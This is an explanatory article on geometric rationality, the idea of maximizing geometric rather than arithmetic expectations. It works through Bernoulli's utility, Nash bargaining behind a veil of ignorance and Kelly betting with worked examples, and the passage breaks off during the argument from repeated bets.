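# Geometric Rationality: Maximizing Geometric Rather Than Arithmetic Expectations

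## What is a geometric expectation, and who proposed maximizing it?

Geometric rationality is a family of methods for making decisions, forming beliefs and settling conflicts of interest, all based on a geometric average. Standard decision theory ranks risky options by an arithmetic average, which multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds the products. The geometric average instead raises each possible result to the power of its probability and multiplies these together, and the best option is the one with the largest product. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant named the family in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of eight posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Daniel Bernoulli had already valued gambles by a geometric mean in a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

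### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a risky option as a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is a lottery. The arithmetic expectation of a quantity f, written E[f], is the probability-weighted sum of its possible values:

E[f] = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

For the coin ticket this comes to $50.

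Ranking lotteries by expected money leads to odd choices. Bernoulli imagines a very poor man holding a ticket that has equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, so its expectation is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed averaging the utility of the money instead, a number measuring how much the money is worth to the person who receives it.

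The modern version starts from preferences and works back to utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put four conditions, the VNM axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
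- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third lottery into A and into B, with the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function summarizes what she would choose, and she need not calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Garrabrant disputes the independence axiom.

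VNM utility has no natural zero or unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff express this, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any preferences. For the same reason, two people's utilities can't be compared without some further assumption, which becomes a problem when averaging over people.

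### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric expectation of a non-negative quantity f, written G[f], is the product of its possible values, each raised to the power of its probability:

G[f] = f₁^p₁ × f₂^p₂ × … × fₙ^pₙ

When n values are equally likely, their geometric expectation is the ordinary geometric mean, the nth root of their product. When the probabilities differ, each value's exponent is its probability and serves as its weight, as in an arithmetic average, so a value with a small probability changes the product only a little.

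There is a second way to write the same thing. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln G[f] = p₁ ln f₁ + … + pₙ ln fₙ, which is the arithmetic expectation of ln f. Undoing the logarithm gives

G[f] = exp(E[ln f])

This form also covers quantities that vary continuously, where there is no list of factors to multiply. It also shows why maximizing the geometric expectation and maximizing the expected logarithm always lead to the same choice. The exponential function is increasing, so whichever option has the larger E[ln f] also has the larger G[f].

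The geometric expectation never exceeds the arithmetic one. For two equally likely values a and b, (√a − √b)² is never negative, and expanding and rearranging gives (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab). More generally, the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, so the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Exponentiating both sides gives G[f] ≤ E[f]. The two are equal only when f is certain to take a single value; otherwise the gap grows with the spread. When the spread is small compared with the average, the gap is roughly the variance divided by twice the average.

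Suppose a fair coin flip either doubles or halves a sum of money. The arithmetic expectation is a 25% gain, since (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. The geometric expectation is no change, since √(2 × ½) = 1, because one doubling and one halving cancel.

### Which quantity, and where is its zero?

Suppose a fair coin pays $0.01 on one side and $100 on the other. The prize has an arithmetic expectation of $50.005 but a geometric expectation of √(0.01 × 100) = $1. Anyone who valued the coin at $1 would sell it for $2, which seems hard to justify.

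The trouble lies in the choice of what to average. Someone who starts with $1,000 will end up with either $1,000.01 or $1,100, and the geometric expectation of her total wealth is √(1,000.01 × 1,100), or about $1,048.81. On that reckoning the coin is worth $48.81 to her, only $1.19 less than its arithmetic expectation. The discount depends on how much she had to begin with:

| Starting wealth | Geometric expectation of final wealth | Value of the coin |
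|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1 | $10.10 | $9.10 |
| $100 | $141.43 | $41.43 |
| $1,000 | $1,048.81 | $48.81 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,050.00 | $50.00 |

The absurd answer is right for a person who owns nothing else. An arithmetic maximizer can ignore the first column, because adding $1,000 to every outcome adds $1,000 to each bet's expectation without changing how the bets compare. A geometric maximizer has to know what counts as zero, because adding the same amount to every outcome can change which bet has the higher geometric expectation.

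Bernoulli saw this and applied his rule to total possessions. He added each possible gain to the existing fortune, took the geometric mean of the totals, and then subtracted the fortune. In his example, a player with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on an even bet. The player's position is then worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats, so a fair game costs him more than 13. If he starts with 200 ducats, the same stake costs him little more than 6. Bernoulli also applied the rule to insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred fail to arrive, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximized expected money would never buy the insurance. By Bernoulli's rule, he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and otherwise carry the risk himself.

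Even for wealth, where to set zero is partly a matter of judgement. Bernoulli counted a person's earning power as wealth, so he held that only someone starving to death has nothing. By his count, a beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats has a fortune of 100 ducats, however much money he carries.

For utility the problem is worse, because the VNM axioms don't fix a zero point at all. In the holiday example, we can compare a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. The lottery has the higher expected utility on every permissible scale; on the scale from 0 to 1, it scores 0.8 and Bangkok scores 0.75. But the ranking by geometric expectation depends on where the zero is. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok scores 4 and the lottery about 3.62, so Bangkok wins. If we instead add 100 to every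 value on the original scale, the lottery wins narrowly, at about 100.80 to 100.75, even though the traveller's preferences are the same. Stretching the scale doesn't cause this problem, since doubling every value doubles every geometric expectation and preserves the ranking.

Multiplying the values has two consequences. First, they can't be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm and their products make no sense as averages (the "geometric mean" of −4 and −9 would be +6). A quantity with a lower bound can always be shifted until it is non-negative, but as the holiday example shows, the size of the shift can decide the answer. Second, if any outcome with positive probability has the value zero, the whole product is zero, however small that probability and however good the other outcomes are. An agent who assigned zero to her own death and maximized the geometric expectation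 would refuse any risk of death for any prize. This violates the continuity axiom, and few people live that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

### Garrabrant's proposal

Garrabrant deliberately defines geometric rationality loosely, as a cluster of techniques and behaviours that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of "natural features" of the world or the self. He lists Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, arguably, Bayesian updating. In a reply to a reader, he said the series put related ideas side by side without much theoretical grounding. He had delayed publishing until he could supply that grounding, but stopped waiting when readers wanted orientation after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The looseness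 makes the definition hard to pin down. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer from December 2025, rebuilds the idea from small pieces because its author had found the original series hard to follow.

Garrabrant wanted to know why expected logarithms appear in bargaining theory, betting theory, the scoring of forecasts and throughout information theory. He argues that these are fundamentally the same case, and that the logarithm is only a product of how people write the pattern down. The geometric expectation of someone's wealth is an amount in dollars, which she can compare with a price, whereas the expected logarithm of her wealth is in "log dollars", a unit he says he doesn't understand. He also dislikes defining G through logarithms, which he likens to defining x × y as exp(ln x + ln y). He thinks people have too little practice in thinking multiplicatively, so they take logarithms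 to turn products into sums. The habit goes unnoticed because taking the logarithm of the quantity being maximized doesn't change which option is best.

These reasons only concern clarity, because both formulas rank every set of options in the same order and so lead to the same choices. Garrabrant also offers a more substantive hypothesis, that evolution inclined humans towards geometric rather than arithmetic rationality, and that the intellectual culture around LessWrong has drawn its members too far the other way.

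Garrabrant's definition depends heavily on the word "natural", but he gives no test for it there. The zero problem suggests one requirement, that a quantity is suitable for geometric averaging only if its zero is meaningful. The quantities in Garrabrant's examples have such a zero. A probability of zero is a fact about an agent's beliefs or plans, and having no wealth is at least roughly a fact about the world. In bargaining, the zero is what each party would get without an agreement.

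The examples also share a structure: each involves a quantity, a set of stakeholders who would each like more of it, and a set of weights. In Garrabrant's *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), the opening post, the stakeholders are people, and each person's weight is the probability of turning out to be them when one chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who one is. In Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), the stakeholders are hypotheses about the world, and each one's influence over the next action is proportional to its current probability.

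| Method | Quantity | Stakeholders | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | expected utility above the no-agreement outcome | people | probability of being each person |
| Kelly betting | wealth | possible outcomes of the bet | probability of each outcome |
| Thompson sampling | chance of taking the action a hypothesis favours | hypotheses | current probability of each hypothesis |
| Bayesian updating | probability assigned to a possible world | possible worlds | prior probability of each world |

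Suppose two stakeholders with weights 0.6 and 0.4 divide a fixed amount, with a share s going to the first and 1 − s to the second. The arithmetic average, 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), is largest at s = 1, where the first stakeholder takes everything. The geometric average, s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4, is zero there because the second stakeholder gets nothing. It is largest at s = 0.6, where each stakeholder's share equals their weight. Garrabrant calls this proportional representation. It depends on a judgement about who counts as a separate stakeholder, which the calculation can't settle.

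## Why does Nash bargaining amount to a geometric average over people?

In a bargaining problem, several people can gain by reaching an agreement, but they prefer different agreements. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains. Each person's gain is her expected utility minus her utility at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. The weighted version maximizes the geometric expectation of these gains, using each person's weight p as the probability. This formal match doesn't explain why anyone should average over people this way. Garrabrant draws an argument for doing so from the dispute between utilitarians and egalitarians.

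### Two doctrines behind the veil

Garrabrant imagines a utilitarian and an egalitarian who go behind the veil of ignorance and forget who they are. Both want to satisfy everyone's goals. The utilitarian maximizes what Garrabrant calls "expected expected utility". The inner expectation is over what might happen in the world, including any coin toss she chooses to make, and the outer one is over who she might turn out to be. The egalitarian keeps the inner expectation but replaces the outer one with the worst case, so she maximizes the worst-off person's expected utility.

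The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. Garrabrant doesn't think the probabilities should simply be equal, because people "exist to different extents", especially possible future people. The VNM axioms don't supply the units. The two problems are easy to confuse because the calculation multiplies each person's probability by their unit to get a single weight. Where each person's utility scale has its zero doesn't matter to the utilitarian, since moving a zero changes every option's score by the same amount.

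The egalitarian needs to know who the possible people are, but not their probabilities. She also needs a unit and a zero for each person's utility, because she can't tell who is worst off without comparing utility levels.

Utilitarianism and egalitarianism both go wrong if people's utilities are measured in the wrong units. Garrabrant illustrates this with two *Sesame Street* characters. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so the utilitarian devotes nearly all resources to cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best possible world gives him only a bazillionth of a unit. He is almost always the worst off, so the egalitarian devotes nearly all resources to him. Multiplying an ordinary person's utilities by a bazillion would turn her into a Cookie Monster, and dividing them by a bazillion would turn her into an Oscar, even though her preferences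 would stay the same.

The problem also arises on a small scale. Suppose Ann and Ben can agree on X, Y or Z, or on any lottery between them, and get zero if they don't agree:

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 0.6 |

A utilitarian who has equal chances of being Ann or Ben and takes these numbers at face value chooses X, which averages 2, over Z, which averages 1.8. An egalitarian chooses a lottery with a 12/17 chance of Y and a 5/17 chance of Z, which gives Ann and Ben about 0.88 each. Halving all of Ann's numbers doesn't change what she wants, but it makes the utilitarian switch to Z.

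### Units on which both doctrines agree

Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of the probabilities and the zeros, but he has no independent way to set the units. Suppose we know the probabilities and the zeros, lotteries are allowed, and some act gives everyone a positive expected utility. He shows that we can then choose units so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian can recommend the same act, and that this act is the weighted Nash solution. The proof has four steps.

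1. Let A be the act with the largest weighted product of expected utilities. Some act gives everyone a positive amount, so the largest product is positive, and A must give everyone something.
2. Divide each person's utility by what A gives that person. Everyone now gets exactly 1 from A. Changing a person's unit multiplies the product for every act by the same number, so A still has the largest product, which is now 1.
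3. Suppose some act B had a higher average than A on this scale, say 1 + ε. Consider a lottery that does B with a small probability t and A otherwise. If B gives person i the amount vᵢ, the lottery gives that person 1 + t(vᵢ − 1). The logarithm of the weighted product is the sum of pᵢ ln(1 + t(vᵢ − 1)). For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x, so this sum is close to tε, which is positive. The lottery's product would then exceed 1, which contradicts step 2. So no act has an average above 1, and the utilitarian can't improve on A.
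4. The worst-off person gets 1 from A. An act that raised this minimum would give everyone more than 1, so its average would be above 1, which step 3 rules out. The egalitarian can't improve on A either.

We can check this with Ann and Ben, giving them equal weights. Suppose first that Z isn't available. A lottery that yields X with probability q gives Ann 4q and Ben 1 − q. The product 4q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½, a fair coin toss, which gives Ann 2 and Ben 0.5 for a product of 1. If Z is available, it has a product of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. To see that no lottery does better, divide Ann's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 0.6, so that Z gives each of them 1:

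| Option | Ann | Ben | Average | Worst-off person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian chooses Z because it has the highest average. The egalitarian also chooses Z, because any lottery with some chance of X or Y has an average below 1 and so leaves either Ann or Ben with less than 1. A geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic one, so no such lottery can match Z's product either.

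The agreement is weaker when Z isn't available. The units that turn the coin toss into (1, 1) turn X into (2, 0) and Y into (0, 2), so every lottery between X and Y has an average of 1. The utilitarian has no objection to a fair toss, but she has no objection to simply choosing X either. Only the egalitarian insists on the coin. (Whether it can be rational to prefer the toss to both of its outcomes is a separate dispute, about the independence axiom.)

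The units also depend on the menu. One unit of Ben's original utility counts for as much as four of Ann's without Z and five with it, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed. The theorem produces whatever exchange rate makes the two doctrines agree in the case at hand, so it doesn't establish how much Ann's satisfaction really matters compared with Ben's. If someone believes she already knows the right exchange rate, say because she can compare how much two people are suffering, this proof gives her no reason to abandon it. Garrabrant suggests that she might still want to use Nash bargaining for fairness, but that is a separate argument.

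### Is the Nash solution the only one?

The proof shows that the Nash solution can satisfy both doctrines, but it doesn't rule out other solutions, as Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in the comments. Garrabrant agreed that his original claim that the Nash solution was nearly unique might be wrong, edited the post, and gave a counterexample.

Three people have equal probabilities. The first can have any utility a up to 1, regardless of what the others get. The other two have utilities b and c, which trade off against each other because b² + c² can be at most 1. The Nash solution gives the first person 1 and the other two about 0.71 each. But if we multiply the three people's utilities by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, we can defend a different point, with a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8. The first person is then the worst off, with a rescaled utility of 0.1, which is the most they can get. An egalitarian who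 looks only at the worst-off person therefore accepts this point. A utilitarian does too, because 0.6b + 0.8c reaches its maximum there. With other multipliers, we could defend almost any division between the second and third people.

The trick works because the first person's scale is so small that the egalitarian ignores the other two. In Garrabrant's fuller version of egalitarianism, the egalitarian helps the next worst off once they can do no more for the worst off. On the same units, they would prefer b = 0.8 and c = 0.6 to this point. Garrabrant isn't sure whether the fuller version restores uniqueness in general.

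Uniqueness returns if we require everyone to end up with the same utility. Suppose an act gives everyone 1 in some units and has the highest average in those units. Every other act then has an arithmetic average of at most 1, so its geometric average is also at most 1. The first act has a geometric average of 1, so it is a Nash solution. Because of the logarithm's curvature, only one set of utilities can be the Nash solution, though several acts might produce it.

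The requirement of equality is less demanding than it sounds, because any outcome that gives everyone something becomes perfectly equal in the right units. An even lottery between X and Z gives Ann 3.5 and Ben 0.3, and we can rescale each person's units so that both amounts equal 1. The utilitarian requirement rules this lottery out, because on the new scale Z gives Ann 0.86 and Ben 2, for an average of 1.43, while the lottery's average is 1. The theorem offers no assurance to an egalitarian who compares Ann's life with Ben's on a fixed scale.

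The basic result is much older than Garrabrant's post. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley held that an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both equitable and efficient (maximizing the total payoff). Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits Shapley with showing that, among solutions that don't depend on the units of utility, only Nash's meets this condition. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves a weighted version for any number of people, in which a person's weight in the utilitarian sum must equal her bargaining power times her weight in the egalitarian comparison. Garrabrant's version has the same form, but uses the probability of being a given person instead of her bargaining power.

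Shapley didn't think the exchange rates had to exist before the bargaining began. In *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, he calls interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that plays a part in theories of bargaining and social welfare. That fits Ann and Ben, whose exchange rate changed when Z became available.

With two people, the Nash solution is also in one sense a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, whatever units we start from. On the original scale, Ann gets 4 under the utilitarian solution, 3 under the Nash solution and 0.88 under the egalitarian one, while Ben gets 0, 0.6 and 0.88. Rachmilevitch proves that when two people divide a pie, the Nash division always lies between the other two or coincides with them. This can fail with three people. Suppose the whole pie is worth 6 to the first person, 3 to the second and 1 to the third,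 and each person's utility is proportional to their share. The utilitarian solution gives everything to the first person, and the egalitarian solution gives everyone a utility of ⅔. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets a utility of 1, more than under either of the other solutions.

### Nash's own route

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, doesn't mention a veil of ignorance. He imagines two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and asks how much each should expect to get. He assumes that each has a VNM utility function and that lotteries between feasible agreements are feasible too. He then imposes three conditions on the solution:

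- **Efficiency.** The bargainers never settle on an outcome if another one is better for both.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If they would settle on some outcome from a large set, they would also settle on it from any smaller set that still contains it. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)
- **Symmetry.** If their positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.

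Nash sets both utilities to zero at the outcome where the bargainers don't cooperate, and lets each utility be measured in any unit. Later writers often list as a fourth axiom that changing someone's unit must not change the bargaining outcome.

Nash's proof starts like Garrabrant's. He rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities summing to more than 2, because a small step towards it from (1, 1) would increase the product. This is step 3 of the proof above, for two people with equal weights. Nash then draws a square around the feasible set, symmetric between the two bargainers, with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require the bargainers to settle on (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence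 of irrelevant alternatives they settle there too.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter their possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The whip, the bat and Jack's hat are worth 2 to each of them, so who has them doesn't affect the sum of their gains. The product is highest when Jack, who gains less from the other trades, ends up with all three. If Jack gave up the hat as well, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product would fall to 42. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten wouldn't change the bargain.

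Both routes therefore rest on the same geometry, but they require different assumptions. Garrabrant's depends on thinking it matters that an outcome can be both utilitarian and egalitarian on a single set of units, while Nash's depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Garrabrant also takes his weights from a different source, the probabilities behind the veil. Nash's symmetry condition makes the weights equal, and without it, as Matveenko explains, the other conditions lead to a product weighted by bargaining power.

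Independence of irrelevant alternatives is open to dispute. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of four axioms and derives a different unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could get from any acceptable agreement. For Ann and Ben, those maximums are 4 and 1, so Ann gets 2.61 and Ben gets 0.65. If X is removed, Ann's maximum falls to 3, and she gets 2.14 while Ben gets 0.71. Nash's solution is Z in both cases. If you think Ann's claim is stronger when she could get more, then X is relevant even though it isn't chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on the choice of units either, so the lack of a common unit isn't enough by itself to justify multiplying.

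### Where does the zero come from?

Nash and Garrabrant both treat the zeros as given, and the answer depends heavily on them. In the cases Nash considered in 1950, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Failing to cooperate then clearly means that Bill and Jack each go home with what they brought.

Behind the veil, nobody is negotiating and so no negotiation can break down. The zeros have to come from somewhere else. Garrabrant says that they should describe a default world, one that is achievable, so that it's possible to give everyone a non-negative utility at once. He suggests that a better understanding of the boundaries between agents might help to define it. This is a direction for research rather than a definition, and several defaults seem reasonable. We might use what people could secure on their own, or what would happen if we picked someone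 at random and let that person decide. The table shows how the choice affects Ann and Ben, who can still agree on X, Y, Z or any lottery between them:

| What happens without an agreement | Ann and Ben then get | Nash solution | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 0 and 0 | Z | 3 | 0.6 |
| Ann has a good alternative | 2.5 and 0 | 25% X, 75% Z | 3.25 | 0.45 |
| Ben has a good alternative | 0 and 0.4 | 75% Z, 25% Y | 2.25 | 0.7 |
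| A coin toss decides who chooses | 2 and 0.5 | 96% Z, 4% Y | 2.88 | 0.62 |
| Ann harms Ben | 0 and −2 | 67% X, 33% Z | 3.67 | 0.2 |
| Ann harms Ben more | 0 and −2.4 | X | 4 | 0 |

Maximizing the product prevents utility monsters from gaining influence through the units their utility is measured in, but a person can still gain influence through her zero point, the utility she gets by default. If Ben could secure 0.9 without Ann, the Nash solution would give him 0.95 and leave Ann with less than 0.38. The closer someone's default is to the best she can hope for, the less she can gain, so a small gain for her is proportionally larger and counts for more. We'd expect this in a negotiation, since a person with a good alternative can walk away. But behind the veil of ignorance, it's hard to see why a good default should give anyone more influence.

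Threats make this worse. In the last row of the table, Ben ends up with zero, which is what he would have if Ann had left him alone. The formula still counts this as a gain of 2.4, because Ann could have done him that much harm. She gets her favourite outcome without having to harm him. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to cover threats. The last row may well predict what happens between ruthless bargainers, but it's a poor account of fairness. We could refuse to count threats when setting the zero, but then we need some way to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to help. Presumably that is part of what Garrabrant hopes to get from boundaries.

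The gains also have to be positive. Two losses would multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude any option that leaves someone below the disagreement point. And if someone likes the default at least as much as every alternative, every permitted option gives that person zero gain, so all the products are zero and the options tie. Nash avoids this by considering only cases where both people could gain, and Garrabrant by assuming that some act gives everyone a positive utility. That assumption is mild for two traders but strong for everybody who might exist, because a single person who is happiest with the default makes it false.

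### Objections to the setup

A commenter named SMK called Garrabrant's definition of egalitarianism "somewhat controversial and nonstandard". John Rawls's theory of justice uses the rule of maximizing the position of the worst off, and Rawls considered his theory egalitarian, but others have disputed that. SMK cited *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* by John Roemer. The proof holds whatever the doctrine is called, but some of its appeal comes from the word "egalitarian". An outcome that satisfies Garrabrant's egalitarian gives people equal expected gains, measured from a default and in units chosen for the purpose. People who object to inequality usually care about how well lives actually go, and two people with equal expected gains can still end up very far apart.

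Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that the veil isn't neutral. Humans are physical systems that don't come with utility functions, so anyone who assigns them one is building a model. The best model depends on prior assumptions, and people can reach an impasse over what someone "really wants" or which systems count as human. According to Steiner, a person who imagines going behind the veil brings the modelling assumptions that feel natural to her. This would be a problem for any method that combines VNM utilities, including Nash's. It's a particular problem for Garrabrant, who treats the probability of being each person as something like an empirical question, because the answer depends on who counts as a person.

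Anthony DiGiovanni objected to the description of utilitarianism because utilitarians usually want to maximize welfare, which isn't the same as satisfying people's goals. If someone kicks a puppy without his knowing, that thwarts one of his goals but arguably doesn't make him worse off. He also doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of all agents wanted them. Garrabrant agreed that he should have specified preference utilitarianism, the version based on how far people's preferences are satisfied. Oesterheld added that economists who study collective decisions almost always use "utilitarianism" this way, because preferences give utility functions a fairly solid foundation that numerical measures of happiness lack.

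The theorem stands after that clarification, but the paperclip case is still uncomfortable. If 99.99% of agents want paperclips, and everyone values a resource in proportion to the amount they get, geometric averaging gives those agents 99.99% of it, though it ensures that the others get something. DiGiovanni then distinguished two versions of the case, and the paperclip makers have no feelings in either. In one, they have as much bargaining power as anyone else. In the other, they are all shut in a box, and he saw no reason to make paperclips for them. Garrabrant had already said he wasn't sure moral reasons could be cleanly separated from strategic ones. But his argument differs from Nash's in the boxed version. The paperclip makers have no bargaining power there, so they get no weight in Nash bargaining, but behind the veil you would almost certainly turn out to be one of them.

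## Why bet like Kelly if money is worth the same in every outcome?

Kelly betting means choosing bets to maximize the geometric expectation of one's wealth, or equivalently its expected logarithm. Bernoulli arrived at this rule from the idea that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Garrabrant instead assumes a bettor who values every dollar equally, however many she has and however the bet turns out. He thinks she should still bet like Kelly because she is deciding on behalf of several possible future selves.

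### Two selves and $100

The bettor has $100. She closes her eyes and flips a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads, and someone offers her even odds on either side. There are now two potential versions of her, one sitting in front of heads and one in front of tails, and her bet affects both.

If she wants the highest expected wealth, she should stake everything on heads, because heads-self is 1.5 times as probable as tails-self, so a dollar for heads-self adds 1.5 times as much to expected wealth as a dollar for tails-self. Heads-self then ends up with $200 and tails-self with nothing, which gives an expected wealth of $120.

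Garrabrant suggests that tails-self may rightfully own 40% of the money, in which case this bet takes $40 from her for the greater good. If each self controls her own share, heads-self bets $60 on heads and tails-self bets $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, and the bettor ends up with $120 or $80.

This is also the Kelly stake. If she stakes s dollars on heads, the two selves get 100 + s and 100 − s, which add up to $200. As with any fixed amount, the best split is in proportion to the weights, here 60 to 40, so the selves get $120 and $80, and s is 20. The geometric expectation is about $102.03, compared with $100 for not betting and zero for staking everything.

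### When the bookmaker takes a cut

Now suppose that a winning bet pays only 95 cents for each dollar staked. If each self still bets her own share, heads-self keeps her $60 stake and wins $57, for a total of $117, while tails-self gets $78. Both would do better to cancel the overlapping $40 of their bets, which would leave heads-self with $119 and tails-self with $80.

Other stakes would also leave both selves better off than this, so the selves need a way to choose one. Garrabrant has them use Nash bargaining, with their probabilities as weights and having no money as the disagreement point. Each self's utility is the amount of money she has, so the weighted Nash solution maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. The selves therefore agree to stake about $17.89 on heads.

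| Stakes | If heads | If tails | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on heads, $40 on tails | $117.00 | $78.00 | $99.48 |
| Nothing | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| $20 on heads | $119.00 | $80.00 | $101.52 |
| $17.89 on heads | $117.00 | $82.11 | $101.55 |
| $100 on heads | $195.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Heads-self ends up with exactly what she would have had by betting her own share, so the whole saving goes to tails-self.

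As in bargaining between people, the answer depends on the zero, and there are candidates besides having no money. If the selves fail to agree, we might expect each to bet her own share, which would leave them with $117 and $78. With that as the disagreement point, they would stake $20.36 on heads, more than they stake at even odds, even though the bet has become worse. Or we might expect no bet without an agreement. Tails-self would then have $100 by default and would veto any bet on heads. Garrabrant stipulates the zero that leads to Kelly betting but doesn't argue that the other two are mistaken.

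### The general formula

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. She wants to maximize

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

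If f is negative, she shouldn't take the bet. At even odds b is 1, so f = 2p − 1, or 20% for the 60% coin. When b is 0.95, f = 0.6 − 0.4/0.95, or about 17.89%.

The ownership picture gives the right stake without any of this algebra, but only if the bettor can take either side of the same bet at the same odds. It also works when the odds are uneven. Suppose heads pays two to one and tails pays one to two. Heads-self's $60 becomes $180 if the coin lands heads, and tails-self's $40 becomes $60 if it lands tails. The formula gives f = 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4, and staking $40 on heads also leaves $180 or $60.

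Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proved this for any number of outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a bettor can keep money safe by spreading it over all the outcomes so that she gets the same amount back whatever happens, so she can treat all her wealth as staked. Her wealth after an outcome is then the share she staked on it times the payout. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the payout term is the same however she divides her money. She should therefore stake on each outcome a share equal to its probability and, as Kelly points out, ignore the posted odds.

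When the bookmaker takes a cut, bets that cancel each other out lose money, so the bettor has to hold back some cash, and the odds then affect how much to bet. Kelly betting can then include bets that lose money on average. Consider a race between three horses with winning chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, where a dollar on any winner returns $2.90, including the stake. With $100, a Kelly bettor puts $27.78 on the favourite and $7.78 on the second horse. Each dollar on the second horse returns only 87 cents on average, so someone who maximizes expected wealth would not make that bet.

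If she could bet only on the favourite, she would stake $23.68 and end up with $145 if it won and $76.32 otherwise. Adding the second bet and raising the first leaves her with $145 if the favourite wins, $87 if the second horse wins and $64.44 if the third wins. In Garrabrant's terms, the second bet benefits the self who sees the second horse win, at the expense of the self who sees the third horse win.

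### The argument from repeated bets

Kelly had a different reason for his rule. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before they become public, though the results it carries are sometimes wrong. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can bet at even odds. Staking everything on each game would maximize his expected capital, but if he kept doing so indefinitely, he would go broke with probability one.

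The same thing happens with the 60% coin. If the bettor bets everything on each of ten rounds, her expected wealth is about $619. But she has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and ending with $102,400, and otherwise she ends with nothing.

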